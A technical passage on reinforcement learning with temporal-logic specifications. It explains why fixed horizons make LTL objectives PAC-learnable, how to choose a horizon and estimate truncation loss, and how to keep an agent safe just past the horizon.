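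A continuing task can include resets that don't end it. Wan and colleagues describe a house-cleaning robot that gets caught in cables and asks someone to put it back on its charging dock. The robot has to weigh the interruption against the cleaning it can do afterwards. They also converted standard walking and Atari tasks into continuing ones by removing the time limits. A walking robot that fell lost 10 points, went back to its starting position and carried on earning reward. When tested on the continuing versions, agents trained on those versions did better than agents trained with the same algorithms on the episodic versions. They chose actions that earned more reward but led to more frequent resets.

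The result matters for anyone who would write G≤1000 ¬fallen for such a robot. If a fall does little harm and someone can stand the robot up again, the formula rules out behaviour that the owner would accept. If a fall breaks the robot, the formula is right and the penalty of 10 points may be far too small.

Researchers often pursue continuing tasks with an average-reward objective, which is the long-run reward per step:

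lim (n → ∞) (1/n) · E[r0 + r1 + … + rn−1].

Changing the rewards of the first H steps has no effect on this limit, however large H is, because the change is divided by an ever larger n. A finitary specification depends only on those first H steps, so no choice of H makes it equivalent to the limit. A long window can still give a good estimate of the average if the system settles into a steady pattern.

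Wan and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every reward also affects continuing and episodic tasks differently. In a continuing task, every policy gains the same amount per step, so the best policy stays the best. In an episodic task that can end early, a policy that makes episodes longer collects the constant more often, so this can change which policy is best.

Graded returns are a separate exception, because they can have a fixed horizon without being specifications. An Atari agent with 30 minutes to play is trained to score as many points as possible, and no particular score counts as success. A designer can create a specification by setting a threshold, such as 10,000 points by the end of the episode, provided that the state records the score. This changes the task from maximising the average score to maximising the probability of reaching 10,000 points. An agent with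 9,000 points and a minute left may then have to take a risk that would lower its average score, and an agent that has already passed the threshold gains nothing by scoring again.

### Whether the horizon belongs to the task

The main objection to counting all these benchmarks is that their horizons often come from the training setup. Cart Pole kept its cart, pole and failure limits when its cap rose from 200 steps to 500, and anyone who uses the Reach task can change its cap from 50 to 100 with one argument in the code. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that each step in Gymnasium returns separate flags for "terminated" and "truncated". In Cart Pole, a fallen pole sets the first and the step cap sets the second. Training methods need this distinction to treat cut-off episodes correctly, and designers can use it to see which endings the environment's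 developers regarded as part of the task.

An arbitrary cap on playing time can greatly affect results in Atari games. The software has applied a cap on frames itself since 2022, according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*. Years earlier, Toromanoff and colleagues found that some researchers stopped each game after 5 minutes and others after 30. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, where a trained agent never dies, the score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. An agent that plays for 30 minutes therefore scores about six times as much as one that plays equally well for 5.

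They also compared the agent Rainbow, then among the strongest on these games, with human world records in 58 games. This sets a yes-or-no condition for each game, which the agent meets if its average score beats the record. Rainbow beat no records with a 5-minute cap, one with a 30-minute cap, and three without a cap. The human players had taken several hours to set their records, so the caps made some of the records impossible to beat.

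Toromanoff and colleagues concluded that episodes should have no cap, but in practice they kept a limit of 100 hours and also stopped any game that gave no reward for 5 minutes. A limit of 100 hours is still a fixed horizon, of 21.6 million frames at 60 frames per second. It makes the task formally finitary, but few people would describe the task as "beat the record within 100 hours". Finding that a task has some H is therefore not very informative by itself, because a programmer can add one to any task with a line of code.

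Defenders of broad coverage can reply that users rarely value success after an unlimited wait. On a project page at the University of Pennsylvania, Alur, Bastani and Jayaraman give the example of a cooking robot with the task "Always (not spill) and Eventually (cooked pasta)". The formula has no deadline, so pasta cooked hours late still satisfies it, though the user would not call that meal a success. For tasks like this, a bounded formula is closer to what the user wants, and the missing H is an omission in the formula.

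The reply is good for reachability, but it supports only the user's deadline, not the software's. A cook might allow half an hour, whereas a two-second cap, as in the Reach task, would come from the needs of training. A policy that maximised success within two seconds might move faster than anyone wants in a kitchen. Even the user's own limit may be vague. Pasta that arrives a minute late is still worth eating, but a sharp deadline gives it the same value as no pasta.

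The reply does not apply to safety. People who ask a robot not to spill boiling water don't want the requirement to lapse after 500 steps, and a longer period without a spill is always better. A bound can still be right if the activity ends, for example when the cook switches the robot off after dinner. Otherwise, the bound in G≤500 ¬spill only reflects how long someone could train or test the robot.

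## Why a fixed horizon makes learning guarantees possible

Even when a bound such as the one in G≤500 ¬spill only reflects how long someone could train the robot, it makes learning guarantees possible. An algorithm can be guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy after a number of training steps fixed in advance, which no algorithm can be in every environment without the bound. Yang and colleagues prove this for LTL by showing that a formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary.

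### What the guarantee requires

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm observes N transitions, called samples, and outputs a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy's satisfaction probability must be within ε of the best achievable. For example, if the best achievable value is 0.8 and ε = δ = 0.1, a training run must have at least a 90% chance of producing a policy with a satisfaction probability of 0.7 or more.

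N can depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, |S| and |A|. It must grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, |S| and |A|. It can't depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them, and the same N has to work in every environment of the same size.

The theorem's impossibility result holds even if the learner has a simulator in which it can try any action from any state, while the positive result requires only that the learner can act in the environment and return to s0.

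### Two environments that look the same

Suppose the robot stands on a square g between two jammed doors. At each step it pushes one of them, and the door opens with probability p. One door leads to the dock, h, and the other to a pit, q, that the robot can't leave. In building 1 the left door leads to the dock, and in building 2 the right door does. The robot doesn't know which building it is in.

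The task is F h, "reach the dock eventually". A robot that always pushes the correct door succeeds with probability 1, however small p is. A robot that always pushes the other door never succeeds. Yang and colleagues use this pair of environments to derive a minimum number of samples:

1. Under any policy, some door eventually opens, and that door leads to the dock in exactly one of the two buildings. The policy's success probabilities in the two buildings therefore add up to 1. Since the best possible value is 1 in both, no policy can be within ε of the best in both if ε is below 1/2.
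2. If no door opens during training, the robot's observations are equally likely in both buildings. In at least one building, the learner then has at most an even chance of outputting a near-optimal policy.
3. Each sample leaves the doors shut with probability at least 1 − p, so all N samples do so with probability at least (1 − p)^N.
4. In that building, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. The guarantee requires this to be no more than δ, which gives

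N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 1,609 samples if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p = 0.000001. For small p, the bound is close to log(1/(2δ))/p, so halving p roughly doubles it. Any N that the algorithm fixes in advance is too small for some p.

A robot that keeps pushing will eventually see a door open, and one opening is enough to identify the correct door. But we can't predict how many pushes this will take. If the robot stops after a million pushes without seeing a door open, it has learned that p is probably small, but it still doesn't know which door to choose. The safety specification G ¬q has the same problem in these two buildings.

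### From one formula to every non-finitary formula

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proved a similar but weaker result at about the same time, that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications. A single unlearnable safety specification is enough to prove this, so the result leaves open whether other non-finitary formulas are learnable. Yang and colleagues settle that question by constructing a pair of environments for each non-finitary formula.

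The construction uses "uncommittable" words, where a word is an infinite sequence of labels. These words consist of a beginning w_a followed by a block w_b repeated forever. A word that satisfies the formula is uncommittable if there is a single ending, w_c followed by w_d repeated forever, such that switching to it after any number of copies of w_b produces a word that violates the formula. A word that violates the formula is uncommittable if there is a single ending of this form that produces a satisfying word after any number of copies of w_b.

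| Formula | Repeated block | Verdict if the run never exits | Exit that reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| F dock | not at the dock | Violated | Reach the dock once |
| G ¬stairwell | outside the stairwell | Satisfied | Enter the stairwell once |
| GF office | in the office | Satisfied | Leave the office forever |
| FG up | up | Satisfied | Stay down forever |

The environments replace the square g with a path labelled w_a that leads into a loop labelled w_b. At the end of each lap, the agent chooses between two actions and leaves the loop with probability p. One exit leads to a region h, where the rest of the run satisfies the formula, and the other leads to a region q, where it violates the formula. A run then satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches h. Learning the formula is therefore as hard as learning F h, and the same lower bound applies.

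The remaining step is to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word. Finitary formulas are those in both the safety and guarantee classes, so a non-finitary formula lies outside at least one of them. Suppose it lies outside the guarantee class. Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite run and accepts or rejects it based on which states the machine visits infinitely often. A loop in this machine is called accepting if repeating it forever satisfies the formula.

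If a formula is outside the guarantee class, some accepting loop must have a path to a rejecting loop. Otherwise, a run would be sure to satisfy the formula once it entered an accepting loop, so every satisfying run would have a good prefix and the formula would be in the guarantee class. The path into the accepting loop gives w_a, the accepting loop gives w_b, the path from there to the rejecting loop gives w_c, and the rejecting loop gives w_d. For a formula outside the safety class, the argument is the same with accepting and rejecting swapped.

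A finitary formula has no uncommittable word, because once the copies of w_b extend past step H, no later exit can change whether the word satisfies the formula.

### What a deadline changes

If the robot instead has 100 steps to reach the dock and p = 0.000001, the correct door opens in time with probability 1 − (1 − p)^100, or about 0.0001. The best policy satisfies F≤100 h with that probability and the worst with probability 0. For any ε above 0.0001, every policy is within ε of optimal, and the learner needs no samples. The best policy satisfies G≤100 ¬q with probability 1 and the worst with probability about 0.9999.

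| p | Minimum samples for F h, with δ = 0.1 | Best probability of F≤100 h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | over 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 161 | 0.63 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | 0.095 |
| 0.0001 | 16,094 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million | 0.0001 |

As the doors get harder to open, the learner needs more samples to tell them apart, but under the deadline the choice between them matters less. With ε = 0.1, it matters only if p is above about 0.00105. For any such p, 1,528 pushes on one door are enough for δ = 0.1. The door stays shut throughout with probability at most 0.2, and in that case a random guess is still right half the time. In general, this learner needs

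N = H · log(2δ) / log(1 − ε)

pushes, a number that does not involve p.

The guarantee compares the learned policy only with the best policy available, so a robot that docks in one run out of 10,000 can be near-optimal for F≤100 h and still be useless to its owner. If the owner would have waited ten million steps for the robot to dock, the deadline makes the problem learnable by ignoring any docking after step 100, even though the owner cared about it.

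### How many samples a finitary formula needs

To prove that every finitary formula is learnable, Yang and colleagues turn the formula into a reward problem that an existing algorithm can solve. They translate it into an automaton, add the automaton's state to the state of the environment, and give a reward of 1 when the automaton first accepts. The expected total reward is then the satisfaction probability. No reward can arrive after step H, so the problem has a finite horizon, and they apply ORLC, an algorithm that Dann, Li, Wei and Brunskill published in 2019. The number of samples is at most

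Õ( ( |S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε ) · log(1/δ) ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and |S| has to include the automaton. This means multiplying the number of environment states by the number of automaton states, which in the worst case is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Many common tasks need far less. For reach-avoid, three automaton states are enough ("still going", "docked" and "failed"), provided that the learning algorithm counts the steps itself.

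The bound is still too large to serve as a practical training budget. With 100 states, 5 actions, H = 200 and ε = δ = 0.1, the second term is roughly 10¹⁵ samples before the hidden factors, and doubling H multiplies it by 16. This is a worst-case upper bound, so a particular task may need far fewer samples, as the two-door example does. The bound is useful mainly because it shows that a finite number of samples is enough and that this number doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

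The steep growth with H may be avoidable, because a specification gives a total reward of at most 1 per run, however long the run is. "Horizon-free" bounds are for this setting. They count episodes instead of transitions and are meant to barely grow with H. ORLC's bound is not horizon-free, since it still contains H² and H³ when counted in episodes.

In the two-door example, the number of episodes needed can stay constant as H grows. With ε = δ = 0.1, the robot needs 1,528 pushes at H = 100, which take 16 episodes. At H = 1,000 it needs 15,276 pushes, which again take 16 episodes because each episode allows ten times as many pushes. This works only if p is the same at every step, since otherwise the robot would have to learn about each step separately. The MDPs considered here have fixed probabilities, so finitary specifications meet both conditions.

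The number of transitions needed for learning must grow with H. Repeating the lower-bound argument with a deadline gives a minimum of about 720 pushes at H = 100 and 7,200 at H = 1,000. A horizon-free bound could therefore reduce the growth from H³ or H⁴ to roughly H, but no further.

### Fifteen algorithms on the two-door problem

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms for LTL need more samples as p falls. The 15 algorithms combined five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three learning methods (Q-learning, Double Q-learning and SARSA(λ)). The main task was F h in an environment like the one with two doors. They used five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001 and 21 training lengths between 10 and 100,000 samples. They repeated the training many times for each setting to estimate how often the learned policy came within ε = 0.1 of the best.

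For every p, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 as training got longer, and the rise came later for smaller p. A second task, F goal on a grid with sticky squares and traps, gave similar results. Both formulas are non-finitary, so the experiment supports the impossibility half of the theorem but does not test whether a deadline would have helped.

The paper describes the number of samples needed for a 90 percent success rate as growing exponentially as p decreases, but its lower bound grows only roughly in proportion to 1/p, from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to 1,609 at p = 0.001. Both can be true if "exponentially" refers to the steps of the experiment, each of which shrinks p by a constant factor. Growth exponential in 1/p would be far steeper and hard to reconcile with all 15 algorithms converging within 100,000 samples, after some tuning of their settings.

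### Guarantees that rely on knowledge of the environment

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every environment, but a designer who can exclude some environments may still get a guarantee for an unbounded formula. If the robot's owner knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, the two-door problem needs only about 1,609 samples for δ = 0.1. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and others that gives a PAC guarantee when the user declares this minimum probability.

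The minimum is hard to know because it depends on the rarest event in the building, which nobody is likely to have measured. The guarantee no longer holds if the declared value is too high, but a very low value makes training take very long. Other algorithms require different knowledge, such as which transitions are possible or how quickly the environment settles into a steady pattern.

The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) takes a user-supplied upper bound ℓ on the "expected conditional distance", the average number of steps a policy takes to reach the target, with runs that never reach it counted as 0. It finds a policy within ε of the best among all policies whose distance is at most ℓ. The expected number of samples is O(|S|⁶|A|ℓ³/ε⁶), ignoring logarithmic factors.

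The algorithm can safely ignore late arrivals because the average is bounded. If a policy's distance is at most ℓ, the policy reaches the target after step 4ℓ/ε with probability at most ε/4, since otherwise the late runs alone would push the average above ℓ. With ℓ = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm can ignore everything after step 40,000. It therefore uses a fixed horizon internally, calculated from the user's bound on the average.

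Svoboda and colleagues also prove that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to ℓ, even in an environment with only one real decision. They describe ℓ as an external parameter that a user can choose without any assumptions about the environment. This is true of their guarantee, which covers only policies within the limit. Extending the guarantee to plain F target requires ℓ to be at least the distance of some optimal policy, which depends on the environment. In the two-door problem the distance is 1/p, so choosing ℓ = 1,000 covers F h only if p is at least 0.001. Even in a chain of only eleven states, where each step advances with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns the robot to the start, the distance is at least ten billion steps.

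A designer can also let the algorithm determine ε instead of choosing it in advance. As Yang and colleagues describe it, a 2019 algorithm by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger uses its full time budget and then returns a policy with the smallest ε it can prove. In the worst case, that ε is 1, which guarantees nothing.

### Objectives in which the future fades

Another option is to change the objective so that distant events matter less. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) gives each temporal operator a discount factor λ below 1. A run that first docks at step n scores λⁿ for F dock, and a run that first enters a stairwell at step n scores 1 − λⁿ for G ¬stairwell. Two runs that agree for long enough have nearly the same score. With λ = 0.99, runs that agree for 230 steps have scores within ε = 0.1 of each other, so the learner can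 cut runs off there and use a finite-horizon algorithm.

Discounting preserves the difference between GF and FG, which finite traces lose. However, the discounted score is not a satisfaction probability, and it can rank a run that violates the specification above one that satisfies it. Suppose the specification is F dock ∧ G ¬stairwell, with λ = 0.99, and "and" takes the lower of the two scores. A robot that docks at step 10 and falls down the stairs at step 69 scores about 0.50, while one that docks at step 200 and never falls scores 0.13. Alur and colleagues also show that an optimal policy may need unlimited memory if the operators have different discount factors, although finite memory is always enough for a near-optimal one.

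Geometric LTL, which Littman and others proposed in 2017, replaces the fixed deadline with a random one. At each step, each operator expires with probability θ. If θ = 0.01, the robot has about 100 steps on average to satisfy F dock, and a run that docks at step 100 counts as a success with a probability of only about 0.37.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that geometric LTL is learnable. Their proof cuts runs off at a horizon that grows quickly with the number of operators. With ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.01, the horizon is about 230 steps for one operator and about 23,000 for two.

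The 2023 paper derives this from a general condition called uniform continuity. Suppose an objective assigns a score to each run. It is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is some H such that any two runs that agree through step H have scores within ε of each other. Every such objective is PAC-learnable, and if a program can also compute the score to any accuracy, it can compute H and learn the objective. For a yes-or-no specification, two scores that differ by less than 1 must be equal, so the condition reduces to being finitary. Discounted rewards also satisfy the condition, because rewards far in the future hardly change the total.

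This more general result does not guarantee that N is polynomial, because the proof treats the entire history of a run as its state. With 100 environment states, 5 actions and a horizon of 230 steps, the number of possible histories has more than 600 digits. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Yang and colleagues give the example of an objective that assigns 0 to the infinite sequence abaabaaab… and 1 to all others. This objective is not continuous, but it is still learnable, because no policy in a finite environment has a positive chance of producing that sequence and so every policy is optimal.

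Several algorithms for LTL optimise a discounted objective whose optimal policy is also optimal for the original formula when the discount factors are close enough to 1. This objective is learnable for any fixed discount factors, but how close to 1 they must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to the formula. Alur and colleagues show that a better translation cannot fully solve this, because no reduction from safety or reachability to discounted rewards ensures that a near-optimal policy for the rewards is also near-optimal for the original specification.

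### Convergence without a stopping time

The last option is to drop the requirement that N be fixed in advance. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) adapts the algorithms that need to know the minimum transition probability by having the learner guess it. In stage k, the learner sets its guess, ε and δ all to 1/2^k, collects enough samples for a PAC guarantee under that guess, and outputs a policy.

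From some stage on, the guess is low enough for the guarantee to be valid. If the true minimum is 0.000001, this happens at stage 20. Among policies that always choose the same action in the same state, there is a gap between the best and the next best. Later, ε falls below this gap, and any such policy within ε of the best must then be optimal. The failure probabilities of all the stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. After some stage, the learner therefore outputs only optimal policies. This is stronger than ordinary convergence, in which the satisfaction probability approaches the best value but may never reach it.

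The stage at which this begins depends on the minimum probability and the gap between policies, and the learner knows neither. Palasamudram and colleagues report that optimal policies appeared quickly on standard benchmarks, which suggests that the wait can be short in practice. They also list expected distance, like the minimum probability, as an internal parameter that a learner typically does not know. This seems to conflict with the 2024 paper, which describes expected distance as external, although all three people who wrote that paper also worked on this one.

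## Choosing the horizon

Every value of H makes a task learnable in principle, so the theory leaves the choice to the designer. A workable order is:

1. If the task has a real deadline, convert it into steps and use that number.
2. Otherwise, choose H large enough that cutting runs off there loses only a tolerable amount of satisfaction probability.
3. Check that training and computation at that H are affordable.
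4. Compare the results with those at H/2 and 2H.

The second step suits reachability but often fails for safety. A robot with any steady risk of falling will eventually fall, and only an enormous H would include nearly all of the falls. The designer then has to ask what staying safe for H steps implies about longer use.

### From seconds to steps

A ten-second deadline is H = 100 for a robot that makes 10 decisions per second (10 Hz) and H = 1,000 at 100 Hz. The general sample bound for finitary formulas contains H⁴, so the faster rate can multiply the bound by up to 10,000 for the same task. For the robot to stay safe for ten seconds with probability 0.99, its risk per step can be at most about 1 in 10,000 at 10 Hz, but only about 1 in 100,000 at 100 Hz.

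A step count therefore means little without the number of steps per second. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper in episodes of 200 steps. They equate a million steps with two hours, so each episode lasted about 1.5 seconds.

Deciding less often shortens H, but each mistake then lasts longer. *Stabilising viscous extensional flows using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which an agent steers a drop in a moving fluid, reports that learning became erratic with large time steps because a bad action could carry the drop further from its target. A robot that decides infrequently can also cross the edge of a stairwell between two decisions. One compromise is to choose actions at 10 Hz and read the sensors at 100 Hz, labelling a step *stairwell* if any of its ten readings shows a stairwell.

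### What a cut-off loses

Let T be the step at which a run first reaches the target, with T = ∞ if it never does. Replacing F target with F≤H target costs a policy π

P_π(F target) − P_π(F≤H target) = P_π(H < T < ∞),

the probability of arriving, but late. This is the truncation loss.

The loss is at most ℓ/H, where ℓ is the expected conditional distance of Svoboda and colleagues, which counts runs that never arrive as 0. This is Markov's inequality. Each run that arrives after step H contributes more than H to the average, so ℓ is at least H times the probability of such a run. If ℓ = 50 and the designer tolerates a loss of 0.05, then H = 50/0.05 = 1,000 is enough.

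Now suppose the robot has a 1 in 50 chance of arriving at each step. Its arrival time is then geometric with mean 50, and the loss is exactly 0.98^H, which first falls below 0.05 at H = 149.

The two answers differ because Markov's inequality has to cover every pattern of arrivals with the same average. Imagine a policy that arrives at exactly step 1,000 in 5% of runs and never arrives in the rest. Its ℓ is also 50, but any H below 1,000 loses all of its successes. A geometric arrival time rules out such late clusters, since the number of runs still waiting shrinks by 2% at every step. The gap widens as the tolerance gets stricter:

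| Tolerated loss | H from the mean alone | H from the mean of T² | H if arrival is geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 223 | 114 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 315 | 149 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 704 | 228 |
| 0.001 | 50,000 | 2,225 | 342 |

The third column uses the bound E[T²]/H², again counting runs that never arrive as 0. For the geometric case, E[T²] is 4,950. A designer who can estimate E[T²] gets much of the reduction in the horizon without assuming a particular distribution for T.

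Estimates of either average must account for runs that stop before they arrive. If every recorded run stops at step 200, averaging the recorded arrivals misses all the later ones and makes ℓ look too small. The remedy is to make some trial runs with a generous cap and treat those that reach it as unfinished. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this approach for language-model agents in episodes of 20 steps. An agent that has not made a certain move by step 20 counts as "right-censored", meaning that its time is known only to be more than 20. A Kaplan–Meier curve then estimates the share of runs still waiting at each step. Dividing the arrivals at a step by the number of runs still under observation gives the chance of arriving at that step, and the curve multiplies together the chances of not arriving at each step so far. The curve can combine runs with different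 caps, but it ends at the longest one.

A robot that has fallen down the stairs will never dock, so it is not censored in this sense. Treating it as censored would assume that it was still as likely to dock as the robots that are still driving.

The estimate of ℓ also depends on the policy that produced the runs. A robot wanders early in training, so an estimate from those runs is likely to be too high for the policy it eventually learns. If a policy that is optimal without a deadline has distance ℓ, the best policy for F≤H target falls short of the no-deadline optimum by at most ℓ/H.

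Plotting the share of runs that have reached the target by each step is a quick way to check whether H is long enough. If the curve is still climbing at the cut-off, H is probably too short. This plot differs from a learning curve, which shows performance against the amount of training. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats a learning curve that is still rising as a sign of early learning, and the solution to that is more training, whatever H is.

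### What a longer horizon costs

On physical equipment, a larger H can also mean a longer wait. In *Model-free reinforcement learning with noisy actions for automated experimental control in optics*, Richtmann, Schmiesing and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to aim a laser into an optical fibre by tilting mirrors. Each step took about a second. They capped episodes at 30 steps, but training the agent to reach 90% efficiency still took nearly four days. With the cautious H = 1,000 from Markov's inequality, a single episode could last about 17 minutes.

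A needlessly long horizon can also make a guarantee useless. In *SPoRt*, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) retrain a safe policy to perform a task better, allowing each action to become at most α times as likely as before. They prove that, over a horizon of H steps, this multiplies the bound on the probability of violating the specification by at most α^H. Their robot had a reach-avoid task with a 100-step limit but usually finished much sooner. They cut the recorded runs at every length up to 100, counted the failures at each length, and picked the H that permitted the largest α, which gave H = 21 and α = 1.246.

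With that α, the factor is about 100 at H = 21 and over 3 billion at H = 100. The allowed violation probability was 1, which every policy meets, so the example shows how to choose H but certifies nothing useful.

### Comparing H/2, H and 2H

One set of runs of length 2H shows how often a single policy succeeds by H/2, H and 2H. If the rate barely changes, H/2 may be enough. If it rises at every doubling, the designer should lengthen H or openly accept that a limit of H steps excludes some successes. A policy that takes the number of remaining steps as an input is harder to test this way, because its training doesn't cover steps after H. The designer then has to train it separately for each horizon.

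When agents are trained separately for each horizon, a fair comparison gives every horizon the same total number of training steps. *Stabilising viscous extensional flows* compares episodes of 40, 50, 80 and 100 steps, with 40,000 training steps for each setting. Final performance was essentially the same, but agents with longer episodes learned more slowly, so the study kept 40-step episodes.

Other sensitivity tests had similar results. *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows* (2023) compares 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 interactions per episode and finds no significant advantage in the longer episodes. Agents trained on longer episodes seemed to learn faster at first, but only because each episode contained more interactions. In *GNNRL-Smoothing* (2024), an agent improves the grids that engineers use in simulations. Episodes of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps all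 worked, though results got slightly worse as episodes got longer. The available reward grows in proportion to episode length, so comparing raw rewards would have made the longer episodes look better.

These tests measured control performance, not how often a run meets a yes-or-no specification. They are a reason to try a shorter H before a longer one, but they provide little evidence about tasks with rare or slow failures. The Atari scores that grew sixfold between 5-minute and 30-minute caps show that the cap can matter.

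### What safe steps say about longer use

Suppose a robot stays out of the stairwells for 1,000 steps with probability 0.99. If its risk per step is constant, it stays out for 100,000 steps with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, because 100,000 steps are 100 stretches of 1,000. Without that assumption, the 1,000-step figure implies only that the probability over 100,000 steps is at most 0.99. It could be zero if the robot's brakes always fail at step 1,001, or 0.99 if the robot is at risk only while it leaves its charging bay.

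Constant risk is sometimes a reasonable approximation. Slides from MIT CSAIL describe a robot walking on uneven ground whose starting state soon stops affecting its motion as it settles into a long-lasting gait. It then falls at a low, constant rate equal to 1 divided by the mean time to a fall. The approximation requires the robot to settle much faster than it falls. The risk can change again if parts wear, the battery drains or the policy depends on the time left before a deadline.

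Test data is often too limited to determine how the risk of falling changes during a run. In 1,000 runs with 99% survival, only about ten end in a fall. If six of those falls happened in the first half of a run and four in the second, the data would fit a constant, decreasing or slowly increasing risk.

The same dispute has arisen over AI agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, fitted a constant failure rate to published results from the research organisation METR on software and research tasks. A task's length was the time a person needs to complete it. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, and the length an agent can handle with 99% reliability is about 1/70 of the length it can handle half the time. Ord called the evidence suggestive and left a formal test to others.

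Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves behind this conclusion cannot support it, because a mix of tasks with constant but different risks can produce the same curves. The riskier tasks cause most of the early failures, so the runs that survive come mostly from the safer ones. For the delivery robot, if half the floors are perfectly safe and the other half have 98% survival per 1,000 steps, average survival per 1,000 steps is still 99%. But survival over 100,000 steps is about 57% instead of 37%, even though the risk on each floor never changes.

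Repeated runs help to separate the two explanations. If the risk on each floor is constant, two independent runs of H steps on the same floor both stay safe exactly as often as one run of 2H steps, even if the risk differs between floors. Zhao applies a version of this test to METR's data. For five leading models in one release of the data, the results are evidence against a constant or falling average risk, given assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. In the next release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. A designer who runs the test on a robot learns about the risk only up to step 2H, so extrapolating to 100H is still a guess.

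### Failures just past the horizon

A run can satisfy G≤H ¬stairwell and still end in a state where the robot can no longer avoid the stairwell. The robot on the grid can always stop, but a heavier one that needs three steps to brake may be moving fast and one step from the stairs at step H. That run satisfies the specification even though the robot falls at step H + 1.

If the agent also earns a reward for something else, training can produce such endings. Pardo and colleagues rewarded Hopper mainly for distance over 300 steps. It learned to dive forward at the end and would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

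Last-moment gambles are a related sign. In another of their tasks, a car in a slow queue has to reach an exit before time runs out. Waiting moves it forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. Suppose the car is one place from the exit and stays where it is in the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts. With one step left, overtaking is better. With two steps left, the best plan is to wait first and overtake only if that fails. This plan succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, compared with 0.88 for overtaking straight away. The final gamble is correct for this specification if the deadline is real, but if someone added the deadline only to end training episodes, the car risks a crash unnecessarily.

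The most dependable remedy is a condition on the last state. Let *recoverable* label a set of states from which a known controller can stay safe indefinitely. For the heavy robot, these are the states in which it has room to brake, and the controller brakes and then stands still. The specification becomes

G≤H ¬stairwell ∧ X^H recoverable.

It still has horizon H, but a run that satisfies it can now continue safely for as long as the controller works.

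Finding such a set is the hard part. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, certify a small set around a resting position and train a backup policy to reach it. The agent may take an action only if the backup policy can still reach that set safely within a fixed time. Lengthening that time enlarges the region where the agent can operate, but adds constraints to check at every decision. Their proof needs known, deterministic dynamics, which a learner in an unknown building doesn't have. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) instead first uses the initial states as the final set and enlarges it as data come in. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) notes that the final condition can rule out otherwise workable plans, so a set that is too small makes the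 agent too cautious.

Another remedy is to plan over a moving window. The agent plans H steps ahead, takes the first action and plans again, so it never reaches the end of its plan. This alone doesn't guarantee safety. For example, a robot that needs eight steps to brake but looks only five steps ahead notices a staircase too late to stop. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) proves that a safe plan always remains available if every plan ends in a set of states that the controller can keep the system inside. When the set lacks this property, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has the agent continue with its last safe plan or switch to a backup controller.

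Small risks can also add up from window to window, as they do from step to step. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021) identifies this as the weakness of short windows, and notes that longer windows require more computation and can delay the agent's reactions.

The simplest remedy is to lengthen H. If a doomed robot always falls within b steps, a run that stays safe through step H + b cannot have been doomed at step H. The designer can therefore require G≤H+b ¬stairwell and rely only on the first H steps. The designer can estimate b from recordings of falls. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, trained a predictor on humanoid robots and marked both the moment when it predicted that a fall was unavoidable and the moment of failure. If the predictor is accurate, the time between these moments is an estimate of b. For the labels used to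 evaluate the predictor, they assumed that a robot that is safe at the end of a recording stays safe afterwards, and they acknowledge that this can bias the labels.

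## Turning the specification into a problem that can be solved exactly

Once the designer has fixed H, and if the transition probabilities are known, a computer can find the best policy for a finitary specification without any training. The method has five steps:

1. Compile the formula into an automaton, a machine that records how much of the specification the run has met so far.
2. Combine the automaton with the environment.
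3. Pay a reward of 1 once, when the automaton accepts.
4. Keep a count of the steps left.
5. Work backwards from step H to the start.

A learner that doesn't know the probabilities can keep the first four steps and replace the last with an algorithm such as Q-learning. According to Alur and colleagues, most work on learning from logical specifications takes this approach, but without the step count.

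### From formula to automaton

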